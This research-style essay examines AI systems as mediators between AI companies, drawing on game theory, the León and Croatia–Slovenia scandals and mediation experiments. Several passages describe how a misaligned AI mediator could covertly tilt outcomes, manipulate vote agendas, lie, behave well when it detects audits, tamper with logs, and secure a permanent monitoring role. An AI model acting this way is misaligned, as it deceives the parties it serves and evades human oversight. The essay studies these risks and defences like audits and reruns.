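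Advice can therefore be worth following even when it favors someone else. B averages 4.17 with this mediator, less than the 4.67 it would average if both companies chose at random with no mediator. If B knew the odds and had that alternative, it would refuse this mediator at the outset. A tilt that left B no worse off than without a mediator would give A at most 5.33. But the right to refuse does little for B if it doesn't know the odds, because each instruction is worth following once it arrives.

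A misaligned mediator may not care which company wins. Suppose it wants them to collide. It can tell both to dare in one-fifth of the rounds and only one to dare in the rest, choosing each company equally often. Neither company can gain by disobeying, yet they collide almost twice as often as they would without a mediator, and each gets an average payoff of only 3.6.

The companies could partly protect themselves by checking their combined payoff. The scheme that maximizes it has both yield half the time and each dare alone a quarter of the time, for an average of 5.25 each, or 10.5 in total. Any departure from this scheme either lowers the total or gives a company a reason to disobey. If the companies knew that 10.5 was achievable, they could hold the mediator to it. In a real negotiation, nobody knows the best achievable total, and the mediator is probably the best informed about it.

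B might also try to detect the tilt from experience. Suppose it sees only the outcomes and counts how often A dares while B yields. A fair mediator would produce this outcome a third of the time, whereas the tilted one produces it half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the normal approximation gives

*n* ≈ [(1.96 × √(1/3 × 2/3) + 0.84 × √(1/2 × 1/2)) / (1/2 − 1/3)]² ≈ 65 rounds.

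If B counted its own turns to dare, it would need only about 55 rounds to catch the mediator. But if the mediator tilted the odds half as far, catching it by the original method would take about 260 rounds, and A's expected payoff would still be 5.42 to B's 4.58. The companies negotiate a treaty only once, so they would not have enough rounds to detect the bias.

Users of the same mediator could pool their records, which would reveal a shared bias sooner, but they would have to disclose some of what they hired the mediator to keep secret. The records would also show no bias if a misaligned system treated everyone fairly until it handled a treaty that mattered to it.

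### Deals that no mediator can find

A mediator can't always arrange a worthwhile deal, however capable it is. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies one buyer and one seller of a single object. Each privately knows what the object is worth to them, and the two values are independent. If the ranges of possible values overlap, so that neither side can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile, no mediator can arrange every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. This assumes that both traders may walk away and will lie when it benefits them.

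Suppose A wants to buy a pause from B. The pause is worth *v* to A and costs B *c*, and each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They should make a deal whenever *v* is greater than *c*. But B wants to exaggerate its cost, and A wants to understate the value.

A mediator could remove both temptations by making each side's price depend only on what the other side reports. Whenever the reports justify a deal, A pays *c* and B receives *v*. Each side then does best by reporting honestly. But the mediator pays out *v* − *c* more than it takes in, which is the entire gain from the deal, so somebody would have to subsidise the talks by that amount. The shortfall averages 1/6 over all possible values, including those where no deal takes place.

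Without a subsidy, the best a mediator can do in this example is to approve a deal only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. This rule misses about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but those deals offer the smallest gains, so the mediator still captures about 84% of the possible gain. This suggests that the theorem is a modest objection to promoting mediation when both sides have a lot to gain.

There are ways around the theorem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites earlier results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and that a third party who covers shortfalls can make efficient trade possible when the expected gains are large. A government could perhaps cover the shortfalls for two AI companies. An AI mediator might also read enough of the companies' internal documents to work out *v* and *c* itself, which would make the temptation to lie matter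 less. But this would require much more access, and access is a large part of what makes a misaligned mediator dangerous.

A mediator has even more to learn when the parties bargain over several issues. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) models two agents negotiating over only two assets, and each agent's private information already takes three numbers to describe.

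When people have private information, favouring one side can also reduce the total gain from trade. Manea and Maskin (2020) give an example that amounts to a seller with no costs and a buyer who values the object at 3 or 7 with equal probability. The seller earns the most by demanding 7, which loses half the sales and produces an average total gain of 3.5, when trading every time would produce 5. If the high value were only 5, the seller would do best to charge 3 and always sell, and the total gain would rise to 4. In the first case, a compromised mediator that served the seller would block every deal with a buyer who values the object at 3, and people might notice the failures, whereas the tilt in Chicken left no such trace.

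### Control of the agenda

When a group decides by voting, a mediator can influence the result through the order of the votes. Suppose three companies are deciding how to monitor a pause. Plan P uses human inspectors. Plan Q is the same except that it makes the AI mediator a permanent monitor, and all three companies like it less than P. Plans R and S are other arrangements. The companies rank the four plans like this:

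| Company | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | Q | S | R |
| B | R | P | Q | S |
| C | S | R | P | Q |

Q would lose a direct vote against P by three to none, so the mediator first proposes R, which B and C prefer to P. It then proposes S, which A and C prefer to R, and finally Q, which A and B prefer to S. A majority votes for each change, but the companies end up with a plan that all of them consider worse than the one they started with.

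The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed how general this problem is in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). Liu's *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* explains that if no policy is stable under majority rule, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. McKelvey relaxed the assumptions in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), requiring only that voters have continuous preferences, no two of which coincide locally. He found that a suitable agenda can still generally reach virtually any point, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

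This agenda works only if the policies vary in more than one way, since a single scale, such as the length of the pause, normally has a stable result at the median voter's preferred point. The voters must also compare only the two options in front of them. If C looked one vote ahead, it would see that choosing S leads to Q, its worst outcome, and would vote to keep R. A final vote between Q and the original plan, P, would also defeat the agenda, because all three companies prefer P.

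Agenda control also has limits when voters don't look ahead. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that an agenda setter can move the outcome towards the centre of the voters' preferences much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. Reaching an extreme point may take a long and rather suspicious series of votes.

Two companies in mediation are better protected, because each can veto any deal that leaves it worse off than no deal. McKelvey's result is mainly a concern for larger bodies that vote, such as a treaty organisation that has asked an AI system to organise its discussions. A human chair could also try to exploit it, but would need to know quite precisely how every member ranks the options, which is information that members may give a confidential AI mediator.

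### Why parties may believe a biased mediator

A mediator's information can help only if the parties believe it, and being neutral doesn't guarantee that they will. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) models a mediator who warns one side that its rival will fight unless the rival gets a concession. The mediator gives up nothing by sending the warning, so the listener has to consider whether the mediator would send it even if it were false.

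A mediator who cares only about avoiding conflict would warn the listener that its rival is willing to fight, whether or not this is true, because a listener who believes the warning makes a larger concession, which makes conflict less likely. The listener understands this and ignores the warning. A mediator who partly shares the listener's interests would dislike an unnecessary concession, so the listener can take that mediator's advice to concede seriously.

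Kydd's illustrative numbers show how much bias this can take. One side holds 60% of something valuable and has a 40% chance of winning it all in a fight. It doesn't know how much fighting would hurt its rival. The mediator gets a report on whether the rival is weak or tough, but the report has a 40% chance of being wrong. If the report indicates a weak rival and the first side believes the mediator, then by Kydd's formulas an honest message leads to a small offer and a 20% chance of conflict, while lying that the rival is tough reduces that chance to about 3%.

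A neutral mediator will therefore lie. It will prefer honesty only if it cares about the division at least 78% as much as the listener does. If it cares more than about 138% as much, it will lie in the opposite direction to prevent concessions the listener would want to make.

The requirement is much weaker when the mediator has better information. If its report had only a 10% chance of being wrong, the mediator would need to care 17% as much as the listener. An AI mediator that knew a lot about both companies could therefore be close to neutral and still be credible.

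Whether the mediator helps also depends on how good its information is. Kydd concludes that mediation reduces the likelihood of conflict, but with a 40% error rate, his formulas give a 12.5% overall chance of conflict with or without an honest mediator. The mediator prevents some fights with tough rivals but causes others by encouraging small offers to rivals who only look weak. With a 10% error rate, the mediator lowers the chance to 5%. The mediator can't get this extra information from the rival's own claims, because a rival who would bluff to the other side would bluff to the mediator too.

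The model is a reason for developers to be wary of rewarding an AI mediator simply for producing agreements, since that would give it the same motive to lie as Kydd's neutral mediator. A system that reported honestly regardless of the consequences would avoid the problem, if the parties could verify that it did. Kydd objects that the mediator in much of game theory is "really an automaton", which must sometimes let a conflict happen despite knowing enough to prevent it, because otherwise the parties would stop telling it the truth. Software might be able to promise this credibly, even though a diplomat who wanted peace couldn't.

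A misaligned mediator could exploit the same logic by privately convincing each company that it was on that company's side. In Kydd's model, a mediator can't favour both sides on a single issue, although Kydd notes that it could favour each side on a different issue. He also assumes that the mediator prefers at least some agreements to a breakdown, which might not be true of a system that would benefit from a continued race.

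### Doing without the mediator

The parties can sometimes get the benefits of a mediator without having one. In Chicken, the two companies could write the three pairs of instructions on cards, seal each card in its own envelope, and keep the pairs together. Each company then shuffles the pairs where the other can't see. They pick one pair, and each opens only its own envelope. Both saw what went into the envelopes, so they know the odds are fair. The companies can do the same with encrypted messages, using cryptography to prove that they shuffled honestly without revealing the order.

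Company A might still open its envelope, see "yield", and snatch company B's envelope before B can read it. To deter this, B can threaten to dare if A interferes. A would then get at most 2, which is worse than the 4 it expects from following its instruction. The threat is credible because daring is B's best choice if it expects A to yield.

*Universal Mechanisms* (Forges, 1990) shows that with at least four players, plain conversation can replace any mediator, even when the players have private information. The players may still need a shared source of random signals, but that source doesn't need access to their private information. *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) shows that four players without private information can reach essentially every correlated equilibrium through conversation, even when they are required to behave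 rationally at each step of it.

*Cheap Talk in Games with Incomplete Information* (Ben-Porath, 2003) covers games with three or more players. The players must be able to send private messages and make public announcements. The mediator's probabilities must be rational numbers, which is a minor restriction in practice. There must also be a fallback equilibrium without the mediator to serve as the threat, and every player must like it less than the mediated outcome, whatever that player privately knows.

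*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) covers cases where up to *k* parties may collude and up to *t* others may behave unpredictably because nobody predicted their aims. The number of parties needed to replace a mediator then depends on whether they have a suitable threat and whether they can use cryptography.

| Number of parties | What else they need |
|---|---|
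| More than 3*k* + 3*t* | Nothing beyond private channels |
| More than 2*k* + 3*t* | A threat that deters cheating |
| More than 2*k* + 2*t* | Cryptography |
| More than *k* + 2*t* | A threat and cryptography |

With cryptography, the guarantee is approximate, because there is a tiny chance that somebody breaks the code. Two companies that each act alone meet only the last condition, so they need both a threat and cryptography. A group of thirteen, such as ten companies and three governments, could tolerate up to four colluding or unpredictable members in total with private channels alone, or six with cryptography.

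Misaligned AI delegates would count among the unpredictable parties, which is useful because the parties wouldn't need to know what such a delegate wanted. But if every delegate ran on the same misaligned model, all thirteen parties could be unpredictable at once, and the guarantee would be worthless.

The protocol also has to stop a party from learning the result first and then quitting. Abraham and colleagues do this with dummy rounds. In each round the parties exchange pieces of what might be the answer, but the pieces are real only with probability *α*, and nobody can tell until they have combined them. Someone who withholds a piece gains only if the round is real. Otherwise the talks end and nobody learns the answer. Suppose a company values learning the answer together at 1, learning it alone at 3, and not learning it at 0. Withholding is then worth 3*α* on average and honesty is worth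 1, so honesty is at least as good if *α* is no more than 1/3. With *α* at 1/3, the parties would need about three rounds on average.

These results have limits. The replacement theorem of Abraham and colleagues applies to games in which everyone moves once, at the same time, and it requires messages to arrive on a common schedule. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) proves that three players can't in general replace a mediator within any fixed number of rounds, which would be awkward in talks with a deadline. A protocol also can't make people honest about their private information. If a company would lie to a perfectly trustworthy mediator about the cost of a pause, it would tell the same lie in the protocol, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit still applies.

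A less drastic option is to keep the mediator but restrict what it can do. *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk* shows that a mediator can produce any communication equilibrium with a single public announcement, after each player has sent it a private message. The announcement follows from those messages by a fixed rule, without randomness. If the players were willing to reveal their messages later, they could verify the announcement with a single check instead of 65 rounds of statistics.

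It's unclear whether companies could run such protocols on real training plans in practice. But in principle, a mediator that only combines reports by a known rule doesn't need to be a powerful AI system, and often the parties don't need a mediator at all.

### What the models leave out

In these models, a company's payoffs are fixed before the talks start, and the mediator can change only what the company knows about the situation. A real AI mediator could also change B's preferences, for example by convincing B that a short pause is almost as valuable as a long one, or that permanent monitoring is harmless. B might then sign a treaty it would otherwise have rejected. The inequalities above don't account for this because they take B's preferences as given.

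The models also reduce language to a list of possible messages, such as "dare" and "yield", but a treaty contains definitions, exceptions and procedures that nobody has thought of when the talks begin. Much of a mediator's value may come from inventing these terms, whereas a protocol can only select among terms that somebody has already written. The mediator's wording can also matter long after the treaty is signed. A loose definition of "training run", for example, may let one company continue most of its work.

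Finally, players in the model know the mediator's rule and calculate perfectly, while real negotiators often do neither. They might reject good advice because it came from a machine, which would reduce both a misaligned mediator's influence and a good one's benefits. Or they might accept a proposal because earlier ones worked out well, without considering the odds behind it. Persuasion and control over wording add to a mediator's power, while imperfect reasoning could increase or reduce it. The 0.83 that a mediator can shift to A in Chicken is therefore a poor estimate of how much one could shift in real talks. The true figure is probably higher if the negotiators listen to the mediator.

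## What the record of human mediators shows

If AI systems don't mediate the most important disputes, people will, and people sometimes betray that role. The toy calculation assumed good human mediators, who cut the chance of a misaligned system to 17% and gave such a system no opening. Two scandals that broke in 2015 illustrate how a human mediator or arbitrator can go wrong and how much of the damage other people can repair.

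### A job offer during the Libyan peace talks

Bernardino León, a Spanish diplomat, was the United Nations' envoy to Libya during a civil war between the internationally recognised House of Representatives, which sat in Tobruk, and the General National Congress, which held Tripoli. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) backed the House. According to The New Arab's *UN Libya envoy accepts £1000-a-day job in UAE* (2015), citing the Guardian, the UAE offered León a job running its diplomatic academy in June 2015. He negotiated the terms that summer while he mediated.

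León may have taken a side before anyone offered him a job. Middle East Eye's *UN envoy 'asked permission' from UAE to name Libya PM candidate* reports that in April 2015 he asked the UAE whether he could propose the Libyan ambassador there as prime minister of a unity government. Middle East Eye also describes an email in which he planned to make the Tripoli congress "disappear" and to unite its rival. An opinion column, Middle East Eye's *The political fallout of Leon-gate*, claims that two Libyans suggested by the UAE wrote drafts that León presented as the UN's own. León said that people had chosen his emails selectively and misrepresented them. If the reports are accurate, a ban on job-hunting in office would have dealt with only part of the problem.

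The affair became public through a leak. The UAE announced the appointment on 4 November 2015, days before León's term ended, and the Guardian published some of his emails shortly afterwards, as VICE reported. At the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* the next day, the spokesman said the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, expected envoys not to let a job search affect their work. He wouldn't say whether Ban had known about León's job search, and added that any advice León had sought from the UN's ethics office was confidential.

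León told reporters that he had followed the procedures but "could have done things differently", according to Middle East Eye's *UN Libya envoy secretly worked with UAE to back a side*. He asked whether it was fair to call a year's work by hundreds of Libyans biased. A week later, the New York Times reported that the UAE had been shipping weapons to Libyan factions while offering him the job, according to The Express Tribune's *UAE armed Libya factions, wooed envoy with job offer* (2015). León said in a statement published on 12 November by the UN's mission in Libya (UNSMIL, 2015) that he had asked the UAE to clarify the matter and was reflecting on his next career steps.

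The scandal damaged trust in the UN while it was pressing both sides to accept León's proposals as neutral. The president of the Tripoli congress wrote to Ban that the appointment proved the mediator was closely linked to a main actor in the conflict, according to Naharnet's *Outgoing U.N. Libya Envoy Accused of Conflict of Interest*. It's hard to say how much difference this made, because Libya Herald's *Leon UAE appointment triggers UN dialogue crisis* (2015) reports that León was already accusing the leaders of both bodies of preventing a vote on the deal.

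The main remedy was a new envoy, the German diplomat Martin Kobler. Members of both bodies signed a version of the agreement that December, but it didn't bring a lasting peace. UN News' *Declaring commitment to 'peace and stability' for Libya* reported that the UN was still calling for a nationwide ceasefire when a later envoy, Ghassan Salamé, resigned in 2020. A new mediator can win back some trust, but replacing León did not by itself remove anything he had put into the drafts.

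### Secret calls in the Croatia–Slovenia arbitration

Croatia and Slovenia had disputed their border since Yugoslavia broke up. Several rounds of talks failed, as did a mediation by William Perry, a former US defence secretary. Slovenia, already a European Union member, then held up Croatia's application to join. In November 2009 the two countries agreed to let five arbitrators decide the border, and Slovenia lifted its objections. The countries chose three of the arbitrators jointly, Slovenia appointed Jernej Sekolec, and Croatia appointed Budislav Vukas.

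After a hearing in June 2014, the arbitrators began to deliberate in secret. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2016) describes two telephone calls, in November 2014 and January 2015, between Sekolec and Simona Drenik, who represented Slovenia. He told her which way the tribunal was leaning on each issue. They discussed how he might win over another arbitrator, Bruno Simma, at a private dinner, because the tribunal's president would be less suspicious of an argument if Simma raised it. Drenik also offered to prepare documents that Sekolec could present as his own, and suggested creating the files on his computer so that they would list him as the author.

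Sekolec served Slovenia's interest, and he seems to have acted out of loyalty to the country that appointed him rather than for money. The Slovenian government said it had neither instructed nor authorised the contacts.

A warning sign came in April 2015, when Croatia complained that Slovenia's foreign minister had claimed on television to have "unofficial information" about the ruling. Slovenia denied having any informal channel to the tribunal, and the tribunal reminded both countries that private contact was forbidden. On 22 July, a Croatian and a Serbian newspaper published recordings of the calls. The second call was by then more than six months old, and the ruling was due in December. Nobody has established who made the recordings. The Slovenia Times' *Šarec concerned by arbitration scandal revelations* reports a claim that Croatian intelligence made them, which Croatia denied.

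Sekolec resigned the next day, and Drenik soon followed. Croatia declared that it would no longer apply the agreement, and its own arbitrator, Vukas, resigned too. Slovenia's first replacement for Sekolec left after three days. The tribunal's president then filled both seats himself, appointing a Norwegian and a Swiss.

The new tribunal had the recordings translated and gave both countries the two documents that Sekolec had submitted. It found no fact or argument in the documents that wasn't already in the case file. It also decided to disregard his notes, reconsider the whole case and, if necessary, hear both sides again. In June 2016 it ruled that Slovenia had violated the agreement but that the case should continue, with Slovenia advancing the extra costs for the time being.

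The tribunal issued its final ruling on 29 June 2017, eighteen months late. The ruling was unanimous, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Tribunal Determines Land and Maritime Boundaries in Final Award* (2017). Slovenia got most of the disputed bay and guaranteed passage to the high seas, while Croatia got the boundary it wanted along the Dragonja River.

This result was very close to a prediction that Drenik had repeated in the first call, apparently from one of Slovenia's own lawyers. Sekolec may have changed nothing, since a tribunal without him reached the result that Slovenia's side already expected. But three of the five arbitrators had heard his arguments in private, and those arguments may still have influenced them.

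The greater harm was that Croatia never accepted the ruling. Its ambassador to the EU called it "irreparably contaminated" (EUobserver, *Croatia ignores ruling on Slovenia border dispute*). In 2024, Slovenia complained that its fishermen still couldn't do business in waters the ruling had given it (Slovenian Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs, *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs*).

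The scandal may not fully explain Croatia's withdrawal. Croatia had joined the EU in 2013, so it already had the main thing it wanted from the agreement. Zoran Milanović, its prime minister at the time of the leak, later described the arbitration as the result of blackmail and called the withdrawal one of his favourite decisions. The corrupt arbitrator gave Croatia a respectable reason to leave. If somebody found a serious fault in a widely used AI mediator, every party that regretted a deal it had mediated would have a similar excuse at the same time.

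### Does mediated peace last?

Two scandals can't show how mediators usually perform, but mediators have handled enough international crises to look for a pattern. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*, by Fey and Ramsay, cites a count in which third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996.

In *Agreement without Peace* (2008), the political scientist Kyle Beardsley examined crises from 1918 to 2001. He argues that mediation helps the parties find acceptable terms at first but can also create artificial incentives to settle, such as a powerful mediator's offer of aid or threat of sanctions. When the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, the agreement may be less durable than one they would have reached on their own.

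Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) summarise the results as a lower risk of renewed conflict in the first few years after a mediated crisis and a higher risk later. In his 2011 book *The Mediation Dilemma*, Beardsley tests the argument on two data sets and traces it through cases such as Theodore Roosevelt's mediation of the Russo-Japanese War in 1905. By his account, the benefit ends after about four and a half years.

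Other studies disagree about mediation's long-term effects. Pospieszna and Schneider also cite 1999 work by Werner that found mediation had no effect on how long peace lasts after a war. *Mediating International Crises*, which combines historical data with experiments on human subjects, reports that mediated crises are more likely to end in agreement and that tension tends to fall over the long term. The disagreement may partly reflect different measures, since tension can ease after a crisis and still return years later.

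All of these comparisons have a selection problem, because mediators don't go to crises at random. *Mediating complex crises* (Beardsley, Quinn and Wilkenfeld, 2019) finds that mediation is more likely when a crisis involves many actors and a mix of states and other groups. If such crises are also harder to settle, a simple comparison makes mediators look less effective than they are. It can also make them look more effective than they are, because parties who already want a deal may be more willing to accept a mediator.

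A second selection effect arises if researchers look only at agreements. Suppose 40 out of 100 crises would end in agreement without a mediator, and 30 of those agreements would last. Mediators produce 20 more agreements in harder cases, and 8 of those last. The share of agreements that last falls from 75% to 63%, although mediation has made no agreement worse and has added eight lasting ones. This could explain why mediated agreements look fragile, but it couldn't explain a higher risk of renewed conflict across all mediated crises.

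The mediator's methods also seem to affect the outcome. In *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006) compared mediators who help the parties communicate, mediators who propose terms, and mediators who use their own leverage to push for a deal, which they call manipulation. Leverage worked best for producing formal agreements, but helping the parties communicate worked best for lasting calm. Like Kydd's model, this gives developers a reason not to reward an AI mediator simply for producing agreements.

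A benefit that lasts a few years might be enough for two AI companies. Suppose that peace has an 8% chance of breaking down each year without mediation, and that with mediation the chance is 4% a year for four and a half years and 12% a year after that. At these invented rates, for almost nine years the mediated peace would be more likely to have survived. A pause half as long could still give developers valuable time.

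Beardsley's explanation also suggests that a mediator whose influence doesn't fade would work better. A diplomat moves on to another post, but an AI mediator could watch over an agreement indefinitely and adjust the terms as circumstances changed, which might well make the agreement last longer. This arrangement would also give a misaligned system the permanent role it wanted, along with a good argument for letting it stay.

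### Human and AI mediators compared

| | Human mediator | AI mediator |
|---|---|---|
| **Motive for betrayal** | Usually familiar, such as money, career or loyalty to a country | A hidden human interest, or a goal that no human chose |
| **Bribery and blackmail** | Vulnerable to both | Has no salary or family, but people can tamper with its training or its inputs |
| **Cases at once** | A few | Possibly thousands |
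| **Correlated failure** | Unusual, since people differ | Likely among copies of one model |
| **Chance of detection** | Depends heavily on leaks and suspicious behaviour | Better if auditors can use logs and reruns, worse if the system recognises tests |
| **Punishment** | Disgrace, dismissal, sometimes prosecution | Uncertain effect on the system, though its developer can lose money |
| **Replacement** | Days to months for each person | Very quick if an independent model is ready |
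| **Use of the position** | Can leak secrets and slant terms in one dispute | Can do the same in many disputes, and misuse any systems it controls |

A human mediator who has been bought usually serves an interest that other people understand. Once the Tripoli congress learned about León's job, it knew to distrust any clause that helped the UAE's allies. It might even have accepted an openly partial envoy, since in Kydd's model some bias can make a mediator's warnings more believable. The parties have much less information for judging a misaligned AI mediator's advice, because they don't know its goals.

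An AI mediator has an advantage over León because it can't accept a well-paid job from one of the parties and has no children to threaten. But the parties may instead bribe the people who build and run the system. Bribing an engineer to alter a model that mediates a thousand disputes could be worth far more than bribing any one diplomat.

Suppose that 1% of human mediators are corrupt, independently of one another, and that a widely used AI model has a 1% chance of being corrupt. Across 1,000 disputes, the expected number of corrupt mediations is ten either way. The chance that more than 25 are corrupt is less than one in ten thousand with human mediators, but 1% with the AI model, in which case all 1,000 are. The two are equally good for people who care only about the average fairness of contracts, but the AI model is much worse for anyone worried about a takeover, because ten slanted deals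 are unlikely to give anybody lasting power and a thousand might.

### How anyone would find out

León and Sekolec both had to communicate with the side they were helping, and outsiders got hold of León's emails and Sekolec's telephone calls. A misaligned AI mediator that serves its own goal doesn't need to contact anyone, and neither does a compromised one whose developer has already trained it to favour one side. Intercepting messages would therefore be less useful against AI mediators than it has been against people.

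The victims also need a reason to investigate. Croatia had an obvious interest in exposing an arbitrator who was helping Slovenia. But a mediator that wrote itself into a treaty as permanent monitor might harm both companies equally. Neither would gain an advantage by exposing it, and if they noticed something was wrong, each might blame the other.

However, investigators can test an AI mediator in ways they could never test a person. If the operator keeps the exact model, its instructions and every message, an auditor can rerun the talks with the two companies' names swapped. The auditor could also use the saved model to run the 65 or so rounds needed to detect the tilt in Chicken, even if the companies negotiate their treaty only once. Investigators can't rerun León's mediation from January 2015 to see what he would have proposed without his contacts in the UAE.

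Reruns have limits too. Once the mediator makes a different proposal, the auditor has to guess how the companies would have answered. The auditor also needs to see the secrets that confidentiality was meant to protect. A capable misaligned system might recognise the rerun as a test and behave well. And the logs are useful only if the mediator can't change them. Drenik understood this problem when she suggested recording Sekolec as the author of her files.

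Some warning signs would also mean less with an AI mediator. The tribunal in the border case cited a 2015 French judgment about an arbitrator with concealed ties to the businessman Bernard Tapie. The Paris court of appeal found that the arbitrator had dominated his colleagues by drafting the questions for the parties and writing most of the award, and it annulled the award. Doing so much of the work was part of the evidence against him, but an AI mediator might routinely draft everything.

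### Punishing and replacing a mediator

Sekolec lost his seat and Drenik no longer works for Slovenia's foreign ministry. The prospect of such losses presumably deters other people. It's unclear whether anything would deter a misaligned AI system. Threatening to switch it off would have no effect if it didn't mind being switched off, and would give it a reason to hide its aims if it did. Its developer can still lose customers or face a lawsuit. That gives the developer a good reason to test the system, but it doesn't help once the system has enough power to ignore the developer.

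Replacing an AI mediator could take minutes, compared with the two months it took to fill the empty seats on the border tribunal. But the replacement must not have the same fault, and other models from the same developer may well have it. If a fault affects a thousand disputes, all of them will need a replacement mediator at once.

The border tribunal recovered partly because it had five members and rules for filling vacancies. An earlier tribunal, for the dispute between Britain and Saudi Arabia over the Buraimi Oasis that went to arbitration in 1954, did not recover. Three of its five arbitrators resigned, leaving the two implicated in misconduct, and nobody tried to rebuild it. A single AI mediator would be in an even weaker position because it would have no untainted colleagues to take over.

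Treating both sides equally can undo some of the damage from a leak. In an investment case against Chile, an arbitrator gave part of a draft decision to the party that had appointed him. The tribunal gave the other party the same draft, held a limited new hearing and went on to decide the case. That remedy works when one party has learned too much about the tribunal's thinking, but not when the mediator itself has learned both companies' secrets and means to use them.

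Corruption among human mediators makes AI mediators look somewhat better by comparison. Suppose that corruption ruins one human mediation in ten and returns the chance of a misaligned system to 20% in those cases. The average chance is then 17.3% instead of 17%. An AI mediator that cut it to 16% would now reduce the total risk as long as its opening was below about 8%, up from 6%. Nobody knows the true rate of corruption, because some mediators hide it. But even a fairly high rate changes the answer less than a small change in the opening does.

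### A human mediator with an AI adviser

A human mediator who relies on AI advice still exposes the parties to some of the risks of AI mediation. Suppose a diplomat mediating between the two AI companies gives an AI system both training plans and asks it to draft terms. The system then has both sides' secrets and a lot of influence over the first draft, although the parties think they are dealing with a person.

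León reportedly presented drafts that other people had written, and Sekolec asked Drenik for material to use as his own. In both scandals, the parties or the other arbitrators were supposed to judge the text by who had presented it. A diplomat could innocently do the same with an AI system's draft.

A diplomat working from an AI system's drafts creates less exposure than an AI mediator, because the diplomat can reject a bad clause and the system neither talks to the parties nor carries out the deal. Suppose this halves the opening and the pair finds deals as well as an AI mediator would alone. In the toy calculation, the pair would then carry less risk than the honest, unaided human if the system's opening as a full mediator was below 12.5%, about twice the limit for the system working alone. But a tired diplomat who accepted nearly every draft would provide much less protection.

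Correlated failures can also return if human mediators all rely on the same AI model. While the border tribunal was deliberating, Sekolec, one of the five arbitrators, sent its registry a list of evidence supporting Slovenia's claims in one sector of the border. The registry prepared its own index of both countries' evidence without using his list, so the other arbitrators could check what he told them against a source he hadn't influenced. If all five arbitrators and the registry had relied on the same misaligned AI model to summarise the evidence, replacing Sekolec would not have removed the model's influence.

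## What experiments with AI mediators have found

Researchers can stage the same small dispute many times, with and without an AI mediator, to test whether the mediator helps people agree and whether it changes what they agree to.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind researchers introduced the Habermas Machine in *Science* in 2024. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues, several of whom built the system, explain how it works and reassess its results.

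Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to one another. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32. Another model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, using only the opinion that person wrote. The system then treats those predictions as ballots in a ranked-choice election. The members rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revision.

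The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and found that the simulated election contributed most to the group's endorsement. A fairly small, old model they had trained to predict rankings also predicted them better than a much larger general-purpose model. So most of the benefit seems to come from predicting what each person will accept.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by people acting as mediators, and the machine took seconds rather than minutes to write them. Groups were also less divided afterwards. This is the best evidence that an AI system can find common ground that people miss. But participants didn't have to give anything up to endorse a paragraph about the voting age, whereas a company that endorses a pause has to stop its training run.

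The results on steering are mixed. When the machine drafted statements from the opinions, it weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but when it revised them in response to the criticisms, it gave the minority too much weight. This is probably because people who dislike a statement have more to say about it, so a revision that answers the criticisms moves towards their view. A human mediator might do the same on purpose, since the dissenters still need persuading. But a party that knew of this tendency could exaggerate its objections to get a more favourable draft.

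In a representative British sample, separate groups also shifted in the same direction on some questions. They may have found the same arguments convincing, or the machine may have written them similar statements. Tessler and colleagues report that the original study found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in people's beliefs. This is reassuring, but only about the kinds of bias that the study's measure could detect.

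The simulated election could also steer people without anyone noticing. Suppose three members of a group prefer statement A to statement B and two prefer B. If the model wrongly predicts that one of the three prefers B, B wins the simulated election and the group may never see A. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so these people would lose more often than they should. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions about them. That would work for opinions on the voting age, but two AI companies might not want anyone to see a list of the terms each would accept.

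### An argument over a basketball jersey

The Habermas Machine's participants held different opinions but were not in a dispute with each other. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a customer who had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and thought it was the wrong one. In the scenario, the two had already posted bad reviews of each other, and they argued over a refund, the reviews and who should apologise. Beforehand, each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show which mattered most to them, and could earn up to $3 extra for getting what they valued most.

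The customer was always GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, because the researchers wanted an angry buyer in every dispute. Some sellers had no mediator, some had an AI mediator running on GPT-5 models, and some had a human mediator from the same recruitment website. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side wanted.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
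| Human novice | 50 | 58% |

These differences are not statistically significant (*p* = 0.53). The 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts ranges from about 25 fewer failures per 100 disputes with an AI mediator than with no mediator to about 11 more. An experiment would need roughly 820 disputes in each group to reliably detect a true difference of seven percentage points. This one therefore provides very little evidence about whether AI mediators produce more deals, which is the first step in the argument that mediation could slow a race.

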